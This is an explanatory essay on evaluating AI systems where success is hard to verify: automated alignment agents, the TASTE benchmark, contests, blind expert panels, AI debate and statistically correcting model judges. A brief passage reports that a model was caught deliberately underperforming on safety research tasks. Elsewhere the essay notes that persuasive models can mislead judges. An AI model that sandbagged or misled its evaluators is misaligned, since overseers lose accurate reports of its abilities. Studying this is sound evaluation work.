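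The same task can be easy or hard to check, depending on what evidence comes with the answer. If someone multiplies two thousand-digit primes and shares only the product, others have no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the primes are supplied too, a computer can check that both are prime and multiply them in seconds. A formal proof provides this kind of evidence for a theorem. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a story, or for a plan whose consequences will take ten years to appear.

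### Alignment research as a test case

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes some tasks where success is easy to check and others where it is hard. Two studies from August 2026 tested AI on one kind each.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up and use about half an hour of computing to train a model with it. A separate program then scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the results and build on each other's code.

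The score started from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 64%, 64% and 1% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is 16%. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether the improvement was real.

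For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These precautions seem to have been necessary, because agents that worked towards a single benchmark didn't find methods that generalised.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

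Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a fair contest. Unlike the researchers, the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest measured score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high by luck alone. The hidden benchmark guards against that in the comparison with the original model, but the comparison with people used the scores the agents had been trying to raise.

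*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety projects. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in and pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

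This selection raised agreement. Before discussion, researchers matched one another's preferences 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements after discussion and 77% for the final pairs. It was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that, in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

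| | Fixing known faults | Judging proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a training method | Choose the better of two proposals |
| Criterion | Benchmark scores | Experienced researchers' preferences |
| Feedback during the task | A score after every attempt | None |
| Effort by the AI | Up to 48 hours, about 150 methods | One judgement per pair |
| Human comparison | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, no revision | Scores revised after discussion |
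| Result | AI ahead on all 7 faults compared | AI behind, 60% to 77% |

The last column differs from the first in almost everything, so comparing them is not a clean test of the verifier's law. The agents had two days and saw results as they worked, while the judges had to decide without running anything. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that even the people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model used little computing and couldn't search the web. With more time, the people and the model might both have judged differently.

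The 60% is also imprecise. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so almost no model was clearly better than random guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, and random guessing would do that badly or worse less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Developers may be able to correct that specific habit without improving the model's general judgement.

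Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record only what researchers expected, and a model that disagrees with the labels could occasionally be right. Models can also score low deliberately. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks.

The first study does show that good measurements can replace some research judgement. An agent with poor judgement can still find a good method if testing each idea takes only half an hour of computing and the score exposes the bad ones. People first had to choose the ten faults and validate the benchmarks, and frmsaul expects that human researchers will, for now, keep doing this kind of work, deciding which numbers are worth raising.

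A fairer test of the law would keep the agents and the faults the same and remove only the feedback. Before each attempt, Chen and colleagues' agents ranked a few candidate methods and tried the one they ranked highest. Researchers could also run the rejected candidates and count how often the agents had ranked them correctly. Each run would take about half an hour of computing.

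## How can a system be evaluated when no criterion is available?

A company must choose which of two story-writing models to release, even though readers share no criterion for a good story. It can check the parts of the task that have a criterion, enter the stories in existing contests, ask readers to compare them blind, or have two models argue before a judge. It can also supplement a small number of human verdicts with those of a cheap model judge, provided that it measures the judge's errors.

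### Checking the parts

Some questions about a story have definite answers, such as whether it is under 800 words, whether the narrator's sister has the same name throughout, and whether the gardener appeared before the detective accused him. A program can count the words, and a reader can settle the other two questions by pointing to a line. Someone can also check part of a proof written in ordinary prose by looking up every cited theorem and formalising only the most doubtful lemma.

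Checking individual parts of a work is most useful when people care about those parts for their own sake, as the editor of a detective series cares about contradictions. Evaluators should report each result separately, because a story can pass every check and still be dull.

Small parts aren't always easier to judge than the whole. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks that involve both images and text, divides each task into about 12 checklist steps. Twelve language models from six families scored the same responses. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.94 on final answers but 0.80 on single steps. Agreement was probably lower on steps because a judge can compare a final answer with a key, but has to interpret a long response to decide whether it completed a step.

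Both figures measure agreement between models, which may all differ from people in the same way. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the rubrics of three benchmarks without seeing any human verdicts. The model judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. The same could happen with stories. If someone replaces "the ending is satisfying" with "the ending resolves every plot thread", judges will agree more often, but they will fail open endings that many readers like.

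### Using contests that already exist

People have long judged one another's stories, papers and legal arguments. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes testing AI through the institutions that do this judging, for example by seeing whether a system can win a best-paper award at a machine learning conference, publish an article in a law review, or win a short-story contest. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a precedent, since its official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions.

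The main advantage is that the AI company doesn't choose the judges or write the criteria. The judges are also experienced, and the human entries provide a ready comparison. This option makes most sense in fields where a respected institution already exists and people want to know its verdict.

We learn almost nothing when a model fails to win a contest, though. If there are 1,000 entries, a model that writes as well as the average entrant has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Shortlists are more informative. Suppose a contest shortlists 5% of entries and its organisers agree to include 40 AI stories without telling the judges which they are. If the AI stories were typical entries, we would expect two on the shortlist. Eight or more would be shortlisted in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such contests, assuming the judges' decisions on the 40 stories were independent.

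The organisers' consent matters because many entrants would object to competing against a machine without knowing it. The volume of submissions is also a problem, as it already is for journals. If a company enters hundreds of stories and announces one prize, the win mostly reflects the number of entries rather than the quality of the system's writing.

### Blind comparisons by experts

A company that can't use an existing institution can recruit its own judges and hide from them who produced each piece of work, as First Proof did with its referees. This is justified when the company can say whose judgement matters and can afford to recruit enough of those people.

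*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, had experts in each occupation compare unlabelled work by people and models on 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so even one per task would take more than 220 hours. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 if chance agreement is 50%. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. At that chance rate, a perfect grader could match a single expert up to about 82% of the time, so the automated grader has more room for improvement than the five-point gap suggests.

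An evaluation's design can change its result. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked separately about writing quality and faithfulness to an author's style, and showed the original passage only for the style question. They also registered their research questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most favorable result afterwards.

Expert panels don't last, either. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different scores. Newer models also become harder to add as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A partial remedy is to keep the old models' outputs and have each new panel judge some of them alongside the new ones. If the new panel scores the old outputs five points lower, readers can see that the standard has changed.

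### Letting two models argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to find the flaw in a wrong answer, because the opposing system can win the debate by pointing it out. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

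Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Over three rounds, one model argued for the correct answer and another for the most tempting wrong one, while a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

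In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead used little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden text. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table shows how often judges were right in each experiment.

| Task | Judges | Without help | With one adviser | With debate |
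|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Questions about a hidden story | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Science and technology | People | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |
| Science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% (debate), 84% (adviser) | 77% | 79% |

Debate helped much more when the story was hidden from the judge. The debaters could then supply evidence that the judge lacked, and the judge could trust the verified quotations. When no text is hidden, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

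The improvement from 41% to 58% is statistically significant, but about half the judges started, by design, with a false belief about the general topic. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point lead over the adviser group could also be due to chance.

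Groups of judges did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further. Among other model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

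Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, one model answers a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or objects, and a weaker model judges the answer. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a developer can try the method without running rebuttals.

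A persuasive model could still mislead its judge. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did. When people started out unsure, models could persuade them of a falsehood about as easily as of the truth. These conversations had no opponent to object, so they don't test debate directly, but they suggest that truth alone may not protect an unsure judge. The order of speakers can also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this with model judges on claims about Covid and climate, so researchers should run each debate in both orders.

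All these experiments used questions with known answers. Debate is therefore best justified for factual questions that a judge could settle once shown the evidence. A critic can still help someone judge a story, for example by showing that a clue in the second paragraph prepares for the twist. But if two models argue about which story is more moving and the reader changes sides, nobody can tell whether the reader's judgement has improved.

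### Correcting a cheap judge with human grades

Suppose the company wants to know what share of a model's stories readers would consider good enough to publish. A model judge can grade 1,000 stories cheaply but may be too generous. People can grade 100, but such a small sample gives an imprecise answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. People and the judge both grade a small random sample, which reveals how far the judge's average is off, and the company subtracts that error from the judge's average on the large set:

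corrected estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average on the shared set − people's average on the shared set)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 stories. On 100 other stories that both the judge and people graded, the judge passes 72 and people pass 58. The judge's pass rate is 14 percentage points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate of the share people would pass among the 1,000 is 70 − 14 = 56%.

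The margin of error depends on how consistently the judge errs. For a 95% interval it is

1.96 × √(V_d / n + V_j / N)

where n is the 100 shared stories and N the other 1,000. V_j is the variance of the judge's grades, and V_d is the variance of the difference between the judge's grade and the human one. That difference is 1 if only the judge passes a story, −1 if only people pass it, and 0 if they agree.

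If the judge and the people disagree about 26 stories, the judge must have passed 20 that people failed and failed 6 that people passed. V_d is then 0.26 − 0.14² = 0.240, and V_j is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.240/100 + 0.21/1000) = 0.100

or 10 points. The 100 human grades alone would have given 58%, plus or minus 9.7 points. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts have made the answer no more precise.

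Now suppose people pass 68 of the 100 stories, the judge still passes 72, and the people and the judge disagree on only 6. The corrected estimate is 70 − 4 = 66%. V_d falls to 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.058, and the margin falls to about 5.5 points. The human grades alone give a margin of about 9 points, so this judge is well worth using.

A large bias is harmless if it is consistent. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge that always gave two points too many would be as useful as a perfect one, because the company could subtract them. Unpredictable disagreement makes the correction imprecise.

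Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a refinement that takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human one. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the human grades alone. The refinement makes n human grades worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

grades, where T is the total number of stories and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. With 26 disagreements, ρ² is 0.21 and the 100 human grades are worth about 124. With 6 disagreements, ρ² is 0.74 and they are worth about 307. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

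Using a judge reduces the need for human grading least for the newest systems, which companies most want to evaluate. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true pass-or-fail verdicts no more often than the system succeeds, no unbiased correction can do better than doubling the number of human grades would. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 15. Because the judge makes more mistakes than the system, its verdicts are little help in finding the 10 failures. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task.

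### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often report that a model judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this can produce a false finding, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The average score of six model judges agreed with human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would accept. Yet the judges' scores differed highly significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.00019), because the judges had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. After a correction based on 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

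In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". This happens because a very consistent judge with a small bias gives a precise estimate of the wrong number, and the bias then shows up in a statistical test as a real difference.

The correction requires the company to choose the stories for human grading at random and not to adjust the judge's prompt on those same stories. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human grades for each system or condition. If the company uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next, it needs a different version of the method, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

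The correction also cannot settle differences of taste. If the 100 grades came from general readers, the 56% estimates only how often general readers would give a pass.

### What to disclose about "better stories"

Suppose a company announces a new model that "writes better stories". As evidence, it reports that the new model's stories beat the old model's in 64% of 2,000 comparisons. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know who judged, what question they answered, how much they agreed, and whether the company trained the model with a similar judge.

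Because the judge is a language model, the company should report the model's exact version and instructions so that others can repeat the test. If people had judged instead, the company would need to report how it recruited them and combined their verdicts, because experts and general readers often prefer different stories.

The instructions were to choose which of two 500-word stories was "better written and more engaging". This comparison doesn't measure how well the new model writes longer stories, or whether its stories are all alike. The company should also publish the story prompts and explain how it chose them.

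The evaluation should report how often people agreed with one another and how often the judge agreed with them. It should give each figure both as a raw percentage and corrected for chance, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends.

Finally, the company admits that it trained the new model with an earlier version of the same judge. Some of the 64% may therefore be due to the model learning to produce output that this judge rates highly. The company should also say how many versions of the model it tested before choosing this one.

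The company then runs a better test with 200 general readers, giving each a different, randomly chosen pair of stories without saying which model wrote which. The readers choose the new model's story in 53% of pairs, while the judge chooses it in 65% of the same pairs, and the two disagree on 80 pairs. Subtracting that 12-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 64 − 12 = 52%, plus or minus 9 points. The readers' choices alone give 53%, plus or minus 7 points. Because ρ² is only about 0.04, the company should report the readers' choices alone.

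The interval runs from 46% to 60%, so readers may prefer the new model slightly or not at all. If the true figure is 53%, the company would need about 1,070 comparisons for the interval to typically exclude 50%. For now, it can report that general readers chose the new model's 500-word stories in 53% of 200 blind comparisons, and give the interval. If a separate check finds that the new model's stories contain far fewer contradictions, the company can report that too, as a claim about contradictions.
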